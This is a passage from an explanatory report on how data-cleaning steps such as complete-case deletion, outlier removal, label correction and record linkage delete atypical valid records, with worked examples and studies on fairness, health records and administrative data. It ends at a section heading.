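# How data cleaning removes rare records, and what that does to fairness, safety and audits

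## How data cleaning comes to delete correct records

Data cleaning means preparing data for use by deleting, merging or altering records that look wrong, incomplete or repeated. Statisticians, government agencies and companies that train AI models all do it, because large datasets nearly always contain mistakes. But a record that looks wrong may instead be an atypical valid record, meaning one that is correct but unlike most others in the file. A rule based only on how records look will delete some atypical valid records along with some errors.

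### Administrative data and why they are messy

Much of this cleaning is done on administrative data, the records that organisations keep to run a service and analysts later reuse: hospital admissions, tax returns, court files, voter rolls. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015), describes the statistical use of such data as secondary, and most of its problems arise because it was collected for another purpose. *Hand Writing Administrative Data* (2018), from the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, describes a supermarket that appeared to have sold more carrots than it had in stock because shoppers at the self-checkout were ringing up more expensive goods, such as avocados, as carrots. The same article notes that a tax office's definition of "employed" may not be the one a social scientist wants.

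The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) keeps a catalogue of errors in administrative sources. For example, one person can have several records because they registered at a hospital several times, and someone who emigrates can stay on a register because they never deregister. A family doctor's list includes people who are in the country for a short while, but population figures may need only those who stay for twelve months or more. The catalogue also lists "editing errors", which staff introduce while trying to correct earlier mistakes.

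Some groups are over- or under-recorded before any cleaning starts. Crime files, for example, include only people whom police chose to investigate, as J-PAL North America notes in *Researching racial equity*. But administrative files often cover populations that are difficult to reach, and they are large enough to include underrepresented groups, according to ADR UK's *Getting started with administrative data*. A rare record that cleaning removes from such a file may be hard to replace from another source.

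### What cleaning is for

Leaving errors in place hurts people too. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, records deaths so that payments stop when they should. Of the about 5.6 million death records it posted in 2025, only 12,504 (0.22%) were wrong, according to the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). But a living person listed as dead can lose benefits, and getting them back can be slow, CBS News reported, citing SSA. Missing death records can instead lead to payments for people who have died. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, paid more than $207 million for dead people between July 2021 and July 2022, according to PBS News's *Watchdog report finds Medicaid paid more than $207 million for dead people*.

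*Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) describes SSA's latest effort as the most comprehensive clean-up of Social Security number records in the agency's 91 years. Staff added 17 million dates of death and updated about 25 million records that lacked citizenship information. SSA says the purpose was to prevent fraud and pay benefits properly. The announcement includes no figure for how many of the changes were wrong.

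Errors also harm research and machine learning, so any criticism of careless cleaning has to account for the benefits of fixing them. Duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is. In an example adapted from *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026), a manager who selects 200 employee records from Berlin may end up with fewer than 200 people. Wrong labels do more harm. Researchers use RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, to test software that sorts documents by type. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of its labels were wrong and that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. The best model's reported error rate is 1.2%, far below the error rate of the labels, so small differences between the top models mean little. After Larson and Leach fixed all the defects, the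 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher.

### The main operations

Data cleaning deletes correct records mostly through five operations, each of which does so in a different way. All five rely on an error detector, meaning any rule, model or person that flags records as probably wrong.

| Operation | What the detector flags | A correct record that fits the description |
|---|---|---|
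| Dropping incomplete records | A blank in a field the analysis needs | An urgent caller whom staff never asked about ethnicity |
| Linking and merging | Two records that seem to describe one person | Two men called Joe and Joseph, both aged 20 |
| Removing outliers | A value far from the bulk of the data | A manager who earns several times what colleagues do |
| Correcting labels | A label that a model's predictions contradict | A rightly labelled photograph that the model misreads |
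| Filtering text | A document unlike text the designers consider good | A sound page in an uncommon dialect |

Linkage can also fail by leaving two records of one person apart, and there are many numerical rules for what counts as an outlier. In each case, the basic problem is that a pattern can suggest an error without proving one. Bhadauria and colleagues distinguish a data error, which is a mismatch between the record and the world, from an error indicator, which is a pattern that suggests a mistake but needs judgement. They class outliers as indicators. In their example, a firm pays most employees between 40,000 and 80,000, and one record shows a salary of 205,000. That salary is correct and belongs to the head of security.

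Researchers are supposed to investigate a suspicious value before they change or delete it. *Data Cleaning* (Van den Broeck, Cunningham and colleagues, 2005), a guide for medical researchers, splits the work into screening, diagnosis and treatment. Screening only flags suspect values. During diagnosis, the researcher decides whether each value is an error, a true extreme, a true normal value that looked wrong because the researcher's expectation was mistaken, or something nobody can explain. The guide gives the example of a child whose weight is six standard deviations below the norm for that age. Someone may have mistyped the age or the weight, or the child may be severely malnourished. If the child is malnourished, the other nutritional measurements should be extremely low too, and the researcher can check them. Treatment comes last and consists of correcting the value, deleting it or leaving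 it alone.

Diagnosis is also the expensive stage, and Van den Broeck and colleagues warn that studies underestimate its cost or forget to budget for it. People cleaning a file of millions of rows may be tempted to skip it and treat every flagged record as an error. SSA does investigate when theflagged records belong to its oldest pensioners. *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025) describes how the agency identifies people aged 90 or over who have not used Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, for three years or more, then attempts to interview them to determine whether they still qualify.

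Even when a record is rightly flagged, the choice of treatment matters. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (Tae, Roh and colleagues, 2019) uses a file of six people, in which one of the three men and two of the three women are labeled high income. Two of the men, Joe and Joseph, count as duplicates, and one woman's age reads 300. Merging the two men into one record and deleting the woman's makes the rate of high income one half for each sex, which removes the gap between men and women without changing any label. If the woman is really 30, her age was wrong, but her sex and income may well have been right. Deleting her record discards those values too, whereas correcting her age would keep them.

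### A detector at work

In a hypothetical file of 100,000 records, a detector flags most errors and rarely flags ordinary records.

| Kind of record | In the file | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Valid but atypical | 5,000 | 15% | 750 |
| Valid and typical | 94,000 | 1% | 940 |
| All | 100,000 | | 2,590 |

Only 900 of the 2,590 flagged records, about 35%, are wrong. If the analyst deletes every flagged record, the share of wrong records in the file falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which most people would call a success, but 1,690 correct records are also lost. Of those, 750 (44%) are atypical, although atypical records made up only 5% of the file. A correct record is 15 times as likely to be deleted if it is atypical.

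The 35% is low mainly because errors are scarce, so it does not show that the detector is bad. If the same detector ran on a file with 10,000 wrong records, 5,000 atypical ones and 85,000 typical ones, 85% of its flags would be right, but the fifteen-fold disparity would not change. A team can therefore find that most of its flags are right and still be losing unusual records at a much higher rate than ordinary ones.

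In real detectors, the share of flagged records that are actually wrong falls on both sides of 35%. *Wake Vision* (2024), which presents an image dataset for small computer-vision models, reports a trial of confident learning, a technique that uses a model's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. Of the 632 validation images it flagged, 81 (13%) had real errors, as did 267 (16%) of the 1,672 test images it flagged. The team concluded that it still needed people in the process. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes using the same technique followed by human checking.

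SSA's checks on state death reports did better, with about 52% of rejections correct. States sent the agency about 13.7 million reports between November 2018 and October 2022, and its software rejected about 1.5 million. According to the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Rejection of State Death Reports* (2025), about 773,000 of the rejected reports were incorrect or duplicates and about 702,000 contained valid information. Most of the valid ones were rejected because they did not exactly match an earlier online check, though the mismatch had no bearing on the accuracy of the death record. Others had a single wrong digit or two transposed numbers. The auditors estimate that these rejections led to more than $327 million in payments to about 16,000 people after their deaths. SSA responded that looser rules might lead it to cut off living people. That is a serious worry, but neither the agency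 nor the auditors found a living person's number among the reports they sampled.

Neither case includes separate figures for typical and atypical records, so the ratio of 15 in the example is an assumption. Finding out whether real detectors show such a disparity, and against whom, requires measurement.

### What deletion does to a group's share

The same arithmetic works for any group of people or cases. Let p be the group's share of the file before cleaning, d the deletion rate inside the group and e the deletion rate outside it. After cleaning, the group's share is

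**p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − e)]**

The numerator is what remains of the group, and the denominator is what remains of the whole file. With p = 5%, d = 20% and e = 4%, the group's share becomes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.912), or 4.2%.

If d and e are equal, the group's share stays the same however much the analyst deletes. If e is larger than d, the group's share grows. The share can also fall proportionally less than the number of records. In a file of 100,000, this group goes from 5,000 records to 4,000, a loss of a fifth, while its share falls by less than a sixth. In the formula, p is the group's share of the file, which may already be far from its share of the population.

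### Why values are missing

For incomplete records, the gap between d and e depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, whose names are easy to confuse.

Values are *missing completely at random* when the gaps are a random subset of all observations (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014, *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*). For example, a clerk may occasionally skip a field for reasons unrelated to the patient. *Who uses NHS Direct?*, a study of calls to a British telephone health service, found no systematic difference between the complete calls and the 40,644 incomplete ones (3% of the data), and so classed the incomplete calls as missing completely at random. Deleting such records shrinks the file but leaves d and e equal, apart from chance differences.

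Values are *missing at random* when incomplete records differ from the others but other recorded variables fully explain the difference. In a hospital eye dataset, *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, ethnicity is missing for 47.4% of patients. Those patients are somewhat younger (a median age of 61 against 65), and missing entries became more common over time, so the pattern is almost certainly not due to pure chance. If age and date fully explain it, the data are missing at random, and an analyst can use those two variables to correct for the loss.

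Values are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Risks of covid-19 hospital admission and death for people with learning disability* points out that UK family doctors are more likely to record body mass index for people who are underweight or overweight. Deleting patients without a measurement therefore leaves people at the extremes overrepresented, so deletion does not always remove unusual records at a higher rate than ordinary ones.

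Ethnicity may belong in this last class too. *Population‐calibrated multiple imputation for a binary/categorical covariate in categorical regression models* warns that the chance of a UK practice recording it may vary between ethnic groups even after adjustment for other variables. A statistical test can show that data are not missing completely at random, but nobody can tell from the file alone whether they are missing at random or not at random, because that depends on the missing values. The study uses the census as an outside check. Gaps also tend to cluster. In NHS emergency care records, *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* found 62 other fields with more gaps when ethnicity was unknown and 49 with more gaps when it was known, and the increases were about three times as large in the first group. A patient without a recorded ethnicity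 is therefore at some extra risk of being deleted under rules about other fields.

### Two kinds of loss

Deletion can remove records of marginalized people and records of unusual situations that matter for safety. Discussions of data quality often treat these as the same problem, and they do overlap. A severely malnourished child is a medical emergency and quite possibly comes from a poor family. At NHS Direct, staff deliberately did not ask about ethnicity when demand was very high, and ethnicity could also be missing from the records of urgent calls. An analyst who drops every call without a recorded ethnicity, to compare ethnic groups properly, also drops some of the emergencies.

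Being a rare case and belonging to a marginalized group do not always go together. A man with breast cancer is a rare case in a cancer file even if he belongs to no marginalized group. A migrant whose name two clinics spell differently may have a routine prescription.

Comparing deletion rates between groups can reveal when cleaning removes a larger share of some groups' records, but not when it removes a rare type of record equally from every group. Suppose 1% of records describe emergencies, spread evenly across all groups, and cleaning deletes 30% of those and 1% of everything else. Every group then loses about 1.3% of its records, so the comparison shows no disparity despite the loss of emergency records.

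## Dropping incomplete records and small categories

The simplest way to deal with a blank is to delete the record that contains it, which statisticians call complete-case deletion. The analyst keeps only the records that have no blanks in the fields the analysis needs.

When a single blank is enough to drop a record, more records are lost as the number of fields grows. Suppose an analysis needs ten fields, and each is blank for 2% of the majority but 5% of a minority group. If the blanks occur independently, the analysis keeps about 82% of majority records (0.98¹⁰) and 60% of minority records (0.95¹⁰). A minority group that made up 10% of the original file would then make up about 7.5% of the remaining records.

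### Missing values in the Adult census data

Blanks in real files often occur together, so dropping incomplete records removes fewer records than it would if the blanks were independent. Adult is a set of 48,842 census records that fairness researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Type of employer is blank for about 6% of people, occupation for 6% and native country for 2%. If those blanks were independent, about 13% of the records would have at least one. Only 7.4% do, because people with no employer type listed usually have no occupation listed either.

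*Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) examined whether these gaps fall on particular groups. A statistical test ruled out that the values were missing completely at random. The correlations between having a blank and being female or non-white were small, so deletion probably changes the make-up of Adult only a little. Even when the correlation is small, though, a group's records can be deleted at a much higher rate than everyone else's. If a group makes up 15% of the file, and cleaning deletes 10% of its records and 7% of everyone else's, the correlation between belonging to the group and being deleted is only about 0.04, but the group's deletion rate is more than 40% higher.

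Income gaps between groups are also smaller among the incomplete records. In the whole file, the share of people earning over $50,000 is 10.1 percentage points higher among white people than among others, and 19.5 points higher among men than among women. Among people with incomplete records, these gaps are 3.6 and 11.2 points. Deleting those records therefore widens the gaps, but only slightly, to 10.4 and 19.9 points, because there are few of them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that outcomes were also more equal among people with incomplete records in data on criminal reoffending and on Titanic passengers. They could not explain why, and three datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

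In 2019, researchers often lost incomplete records without choosing to. AIF360 and Fairness-Comparison, two software toolkits for measuring and reducing discrimination by models, removed rows with missing values. Themis-ML removed whole columns instead, and Aequitas assumed that users had already dealt with the problem. As Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out, dropping incomplete records gives a false picture of how a model will perform, because in use it must score people with incomplete records too.

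### When dropping rows is harmless

Complete-case deletion does no systematic harm when values are missing completely at random and enough records remain. In a small file, though, a test for that randomness may fail to detect a real pattern in which values are missing.

Deletion can also be harmless when the analyst wants to know how one thing depends on another, rather than how common either is. Suppose a health risk score rises in a straight line with the number of doctor visits. Dropping everyone with no visits changes the average score and probably the mix of patients, but the remaining points still lie on the same line, so the analyst gets the right slope. This works only if the analyst has chosen the right kind of model, which in this example is a straight line.

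A low overall deletion rate protects large groups but not small ones. If cleaning removes 1% of a file, a group that makes up half of the file can lose at most 2% of its records, but a group that makes up 0.5% could disappear completely. If an analyst reports only that "1% of records were incomplete", readers learn very little about how many records the smallest groups lost.

### Health records that look complete

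Missing information in a hospital's records is harder to interpret, because the records mainly cover care the hospital itself provided. *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, a study of patients with a chronic skin condition, left 29.7% of diagnosed patients out of some analyses because they had no relevant prescription on file. These patients may have been untreated or treated elsewhere. The study acknowledges that these cases cannot be distinguished without outside prescribing data, so the direction of the bias in its results is unknown.

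Many researchers keep only patients whose records look complete, for example those with at least one diagnosis or one visit a year. In *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) tested 16 such filters, in all 65,536 possible combinations, on the records of 12 million patients at seven health systems. The filters overlapped heavily. Only 35.0% of all patients had a recorded diagnosis, but 90.9% of those with at least one medication did. A researcher who requires a medication, perhaps just to be sure that the hospital has information on the patient, therefore selects almost entirely people with diagnoses.

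Weber and colleagues also ran the filters on an insurer's claims for 7 million members. Most of the filters selected people who were older and more likely to be female. They could also remove large parts of the population whose data were complete, because a healthy person who sees no doctor all year has a complete but empty record.

The filters also favoured sicker patients who sought care more often, according to Harvard Medical School's *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records (EHRs) for patients*, the website of a follow-up project. In an earlier study, *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues used a standard scale of physical health to sort 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients (class 4) had about 5 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and almost 7 times as many days with medication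 orders. Any rule that requires a minimum amount of such data will therefore delete healthy people at a higher rate than sick people.

Dropping incomplete records distorts even basic statistics. In *The effect of number of healthcare visits on study sample selection*, Rasmussen-Torvik, Furmanchuk and colleagues used 2016 records from three health systems in the American Midwest and varied the number of visits a patient needed to be included. Raising the minimum from two visits to six removed nearly half of the patients at each site. It also raised the measured prevalence of heart attacks by 57% at one site and 36% at another, although the definition of a heart attack stayed the same. Because the size of the distortion varied between sites and diseases, no standard correction would fix it.

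Poor health adds entries to a patient's record, while poor access to care reduces them, so a filter could remove either more or fewer people from a disadvantaged group. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) extended Weber's work to test which effect is stronger. The study applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four datasets with about 12 million patients in total: two American hospital systems (Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia in New York), the volunteer study UK Biobank, and All of Us, an American research programme that recruits mainly from underrepresented groups.

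In most comparisons, the filters removed a larger share of minority patients than of white patients. At Cedars-Sinai, this difference was significant for Black patients under 16 of the 19 filters. At Columbia, 18 filters removed a larger share of American Indian and Alaska Native patients than of any other known racial group. Black patients were usually second, although the paper's abstract lists them as the most affected there. In UK Biobank, every other group lost a larger share than white participants did. All of Us was a partial exception because most groups followed a similar pattern, though many still lost significantly more than white participants.

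These counts need to be read with caution because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in files of several million people. Six of the 19 filters also select an age range, such as patients with a diagnosis at 65 or over, so they partly measure how old each group is, not just how complete its records are.

A bigger problem with comparing losses by race is that, at both hospital systems, patients with no recorded race had the heaviest losses. They make up 36% of the file at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia. A table of deletion rates by race cannot show which racial groups these patients belong to, and it may miss most of the deleted people.

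A completeness filter can delete most of a file's records without changing its make-up much, so the number deleted is a poor guide to who is missing. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* applied a test of data sufficiency to 454,612 patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and 273,576 of them (60%) failed. The average age was 32 both among those who passed and among those who failed. The test removed 58% of patients on Medicaid and 61% of everyone else, so Medicaid patients' share of the file rose slightly, from 22.2% to 23.2%.

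There is also a reasonable case for filters. If a hospital has seen someone once, for a broken wrist, its file cannot show whether that person has diabetes, and counting them as free of diabetes would be a mistake. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* argues that studies should exclude patients whose records fall below some minimum, while accepting that the remaining sample will overrepresent less healthy people. It suggests requiring that patients get their primary care from the organisation that holds the records. That seems better than requiring a diagnosis or a prescription, because it selects patients by whether the organisation would have known about an illness, rather than by whether they had one. But it still excludes people with no regular doctor.

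### Files that are fuller for people who use public services

A completeness check works only if the file shows where information is missing, and administrative data often do not. In the United States, government agencies can see the medical claims of people on Medicaid or Medicare but usually not those of people with private insurance. A privately insured mother who spent a month in a psychiatric hospital may appear in a county's file with zero hospital stays, like a mother who was never ill. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, call this differential feature under-reporting. In this case the poorer group has more complete records, which can count against it.

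In this model, each person has a true set of features, such as the number of doctor visits, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them. The file contains the true value with a probability that depends on the person's group, and a zero otherwise. An analyst fits a linear model to the file and selects everyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off.

The false zeros do damage twice. During training, they weaken the apparent link between the feature and the outcome. With a single feature that has the same distribution in both groups, Akpinar and colleagues' general formula reduces to

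**estimated weight = true weight × V / [V + (1 − m)μ²]**

where μ is the mean of the true values, V is their variance and m is the share of values that the file reports correctly. When the model is later used for prediction, people with false zeros also get the wrong score.

To see both effects, suppose a person's risk equals their number of doctor visits, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. Half the population has public insurance and accurate records, and the other half has private insurance and records that always show zero visits. Then m is 0.5 and the estimated weight is 4 / (4 + 2), or two-thirds of the true one.

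| True visits | True risk | Predicted risk, public insurance | Predicted risk, private insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

Publicly and privately insured people are equally ill, but with a cut-off of 4 the model selects only publicly insured people. If the model is used to decide whom to investigate, only publicly insured people are investigated. If it is used to decide who gets extra help, privately insured people who need help get none.

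When a model uses several features, it shifts some weight from the under-reported feature to others correlated with it. In theory, the group with more false zeros can then be selected either too rarely or too often. At a high cut-off, it is usually selected too rarely. It can be selected too often if the under-reported feature has a strong enough negative correlation with other features that also raise the risk. Visits to paediatricians and to internists might be such a pair, since children see one and adults the other. Akpinar and colleagues consider such cases uncommon in practice.

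Their experiments support that view. Using Californian census data and court data, they replaced between 0% and 90% of one group's values with zeros, one feature at a time. In the census data, the model selected too few people from the affected group as high earners when they did this to education or hours worked, whether that group was men or women. In the court data, doing this to prior offences had the same effect. They constructed the outcomes in these tests to fit a linear model, so the results show how the mechanism behaves with realistic features but not how large its effect is in the real world.

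A third test used real outcomes. The researchers trained a model on a US county's birth records to predict whether child protective services would remove a newborn from its family within three years. They then set the mental and behavioural health fields to zero for every mother who was not on Medicaid. The model selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often than before. The original file was probably already missing much of this information for privately insured mothers, so the full effect may be larger. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a similar model to decide which families get priority for voluntary support, so being selected there may be an advantage.

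Deleting the affected fields or records did not eliminate the disparities between groups. When Akpinar and colleagues removed the health fields from the birth data, the disparity between Medicaid and other families reversed, and the model selected more Black families whenever the overall selection rate was below about 7%. In the court data, they also tried deleting every training record with zero prior offences, since any of those zeros might be false. The model then learned the correct weights, as theory predicts, but the disparity grew. The model still had to make predictions for people with false zeros, and it no longer compensated by putting extra weight on correlated features. Methods that estimate how often each group's values go unreported and adjust for it did better, with no visible loss of accuracy, but only in the tests with constructed outcomes.

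### Discarding and merging small groups

Analysts also delete complete records with no suspected errors because they belong to a small category. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) measured how common this is among researchers who study discrimination by algorithms. They reviewed 142 publications from before mid-2021, including 69 that used the COMPAS data. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the dataset covers people it scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's journalists, who compiled the data, recorded race in six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other.

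Ten of the 69 publications gave too little information to show how they had treated race. Of the rest, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept the data unchanged. Only two groups remained in 53 of these 59 publications. The most common choice was to keep only African-American and Caucasian defendants, which deleted every record in the other four categories. Apart from the one that used the full data, none of these papers on fairness to minorities kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

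Simson and colleagues offer several explanations. Two groups are more convenient than six, many methods for making models fairer are easier to use with two, and methods are simpler to compare on a two-group problem. In some cases researchers may merge groups to protect privacy. Few of the papers explained what they had done, so these explanations are Simson and colleagues' own interpretations, some of which they label as speculation. Because the groups that disappear are always the smaller ones, they also suspect that researchers worry, without saying so, that results for those groups would be unreliable.

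The practice may have changed since 2021. COMPAS was still the third most used dataset in a sample of fairness papers from two 2023 conferences, but Simson and colleagues did not check how those papers handled race. Some groups had no data to delete. None of the 36 datasets in the main review recorded religion, and only three had any data on disability, and no publication used it.

How researchers group people can also determine which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues examined nine papers that used records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. They found seven combinations of dataset version, protected characteristic and grouping, including three ways of splitting age into two groups. They trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of truly positive cases that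 a model finds. The performance rankings were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the fairness rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04. In one run, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second-least fair under another. The combinations also differed in dataset version and protected characteristic, so merging groups explains only part of this instability.

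### When merging categories is defensible

Merging is generally less damaging than discarding, because the records stay in the file and a model can still learn from them. But merging can hide a model's poor performance on a small group. Suppose a model finds 50% of the true cases among 90 people in one group and 20% among 10 people in another. If the two groups are merged, the model's overall rate is 47%.

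The worry about unreliable results is legitimate, though. If a group contains ten people who go on to reoffend and a model identifies seven of them, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, which is too wide to tell whether the model treats the group well or badly. Simson and colleagues accept that the problem has no easy solution and recommend publishing results for small groups with their uncertainty.

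Privacy can be a stronger reason to merge small categories. A table that gives the outcome for the only two Native American defendants in a county may reveal what happened to identifiable people, and adding a confidence interval would not prevent that. Merging them with another group in the published table is defensible if the analyst discloses the merge and keeps the original categories in the protected file, where people with permission can check them. Merging groups in the working data only because a method accepts just two is much harder to defend. The analyst could use another method, or at least state that the results do not apply separately to each group in the merged category.

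## Matching records and merging duplicates in administrative data

A blank or wrong field can remove a person from the data before any analyst drops incomplete records, because agencies often need that field to work out which records belong together. Record linkage means deciding which records, in one file or several, belong to the same person. Its two kinds of error are missed matches, which leave one person's records separate, and false matches, which combine records from two people.

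Missed matches remove people when researchers keep only linked records. They also distort counts, because a child who goes into hospital twice looks like two children who each went once. A false match makes one of two people disappear from the file.

In Scandinavia, the health, tax and school authorities all use the same personal number, so linkage is almost free of error, according to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017). The UK has separate numbers for health and tax, and education data don't reliably include either, so agencies have to compare details such as names, dates of birth and addresses, any of which may change or contain mistakes.

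### Exact rules and match weights

The simplest method, exact-rule linkage, joins two records if they agree on a fixed set of identifiers. For years, England's National Health Service (NHS) used a rule of this kind to decide which hospital records belonged to one patient. Two records joined if they had the same sex and date of birth and also shared one of the following:

- the NHS number, which identifies a patient across the health service
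- the hospital's own patient number and the postcode
- the postcode alone, unless the NHS numbers differed or the postcode belonged to a communal building such as a prison or boarding school

Two people rarely share a full set of identifiers, so exact matching rules usually produce few false matches. But a single typing error or blank field can cause a missed match.

Probabilistic linkage weighs the evidence from each identifier instead. It uses two probabilities: m is the chance that an identifier agrees when both records belong to one person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to two people. If sex is wrong in 5% of true pairs, m for sex is 0.95. Two random people have the same sex about half the time, so u is 0.5. An identifier that agrees adds

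**log₂(m / u)**

to the pair's match weight, and one that disagrees adds

**log₂[(1 − m) / (1 − u)]**

which is normally negative. The software joins pairs whose total reaches a threshold. Many systems have two thresholds, and people review the pairs that fall between them. Adding the weights up assumes that errors in different identifiers are independent.

Suppose an agency looks for one woman in a register of a million people, using four identifiers with these hypothetical values.

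| Identifier | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.0001 | +13.2 | −5.1 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | +8.9 | −4.3 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.0005 | +10.6 | −2.3 |

If all four agree, the match weight is about 34. Each point of weight doubles the odds that the pair is a true match, and those odds start at one in a million, since only one record in the register is hers. A weight of 20 gives about a 50% chance of a true match, and a weight of 23 gives about 90%. Suppose the agency sets its threshold at 23.

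If the woman has moved, the postcodes disagree and the weight falls to 20.8. If she hasn't moved but one office writes her surname as Hsu and the other as Xu, the weight is about 20.5. In either case, the software fails to link her two records. If she has moved and her surname is also spelled differently, the weight is only 7.6. Lowering the threshold to 20 would link her records after either change alone, but it would also wrongly link about one stranger's record for every eight people the agency looked up.

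Software can give partial credit for similar spellings. One common tool, Soundex, reduces a name to a four-character code based on how it sounds in English, but it gives Hsu and Xu different codes. Lam's *Romanisation Errors in Data Linkage Perpetuate Inequality for Ethnic Minorities* reports a test on the names of 771 Hong Kong students. Linkage found 68.8% of the true matches with the Hong Kong government's spellings, but over 95% with Jyutping or Pinyin, the standard systems for writing Cantonese and Mandarin in Latin letters. The test is small, but it suggests that much of the problem comes from inconsistent spelling rather than from Chinese names themselves.

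*De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* reports that women were matched correctly less often than men, and suggests this is mainly because more women change their surname at marriage. Among people whom the software failed to link correctly, 64.7% had surnames that did not match at all.

Comparing every record with every other takes too long in large files, so agencies usually compare only records that already agree on a chosen field, such as region, which is called blocking. If that field is wrong in one record, the software never compares it with its true match, even if all the other fields agree.

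### Hospital records in England

*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the NHS's three-step rule on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units. Staff at a national registry of these units had already given each patient a reliable number, using probabilistic linkage, names and manual review. Checked against those numbers, the rule made 176 false matches (0.2% of the admissions it should have left unmatched) and missed 3,609 true matches (4.1%). It gave a readmission rate of 51.2% instead of 53.2%, a relative underestimate of 3.8%.

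Ethnic minority patients had more matching errors. After adjustment for age, deprivation and other factors, the odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, 2.4 times as high for patients in the "Other" group, and 1.35 times as high for Asian patients. The odds of a false match were three to four times as high in all three groups as for White patients, but only 82 patients in that analysis had a false match, so the estimates are imprecise.

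The rule did not use names, so differences in spelling cannot have caused these errors directly. Most occurred because NHS numbers or postcodes were missing or different. Patients from the most deprived areas had somewhat lower odds of a missed match than those from the least deprived. Patients with no deprivation score, usually because they had no postcode on file, had about three times the odds.

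Hagger-Johnson and colleagues also varied how strictly the rule checked postcodes. A stricter check raised the missed-match rate to 7.3% and left the false-match rate at 0.2%. A looser check cut the missed-match rate to 3.8% but raised the false-match rate to 3.4%. It avoided about 240 missed matches but created about 2,500 false matches, so loosening a rule is not always an improvement.

The 4.1% figure does not measure the current error rate for English hospital data. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues expected more errors in the national hospital file, where data quality is lower than in the registry. But the missed-match rate in that file fell from 8.6% in 1998 to 0.4% in 2015, and the NHS replaced the rule in 2021.

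Stone (2023), in *Which people are most affected by changes to data linkage methodology?*, compared the old and new linkage methods on 979 million hospital records of patients aged 55 or under. About 91% of the records were unaffected. Among the rest, the new method merged about 6.5 million old identities into 2.5 million and split about 0.4 million into 1.1 million. Most differences between groups were small, though deprivation still had some effect. Without an independent standard, the comparison cannot show how many of the changes were corrections.

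The new method's results on family doctors' records have a similar problem. Chan, Barnett and colleagues (2026) found in *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care* that the share of eligible patients with hospital data rose from 72.1% to 79.0% in the larger of two databases. But the definition of "eligible" changed at the same time, so better linkage may explain only part of the rise.

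Linkage can also lose unusual medical cases, whatever group the patient belongs to. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) examined a file that joins babies' hospital records to their mothers'. An exact rule had linked 42% of babies, and adding probabilistic linkage and more variables raised this to 98%. In a sample of 72,817 babies whose mothers were known, the full method left 297 unlinked and linked 636 to the wrong mother.

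Those error rates are low, but they were uneven. Based on the study's counts, 1.4% of babies with conditions such as a congenital anomaly or breathing distress went unlinked, compared with 0.3% of other babies. Records for twins, premature babies and babies from ethnic minorities also had more errors. Most of the unlinked records lacked a birthweight, so incomplete data probably explain much of the pattern.

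Even a small loss of this kind can mislead if it depends on two characteristics at once. Suppose low-birthweight babies are hard to link, and so are babies whose mothers smoke. The low-birthweight babies left in the file will then mostly have mothers who do not smoke, and smoking may appear to protect against low birthweight.

### Non-matches that are not errors

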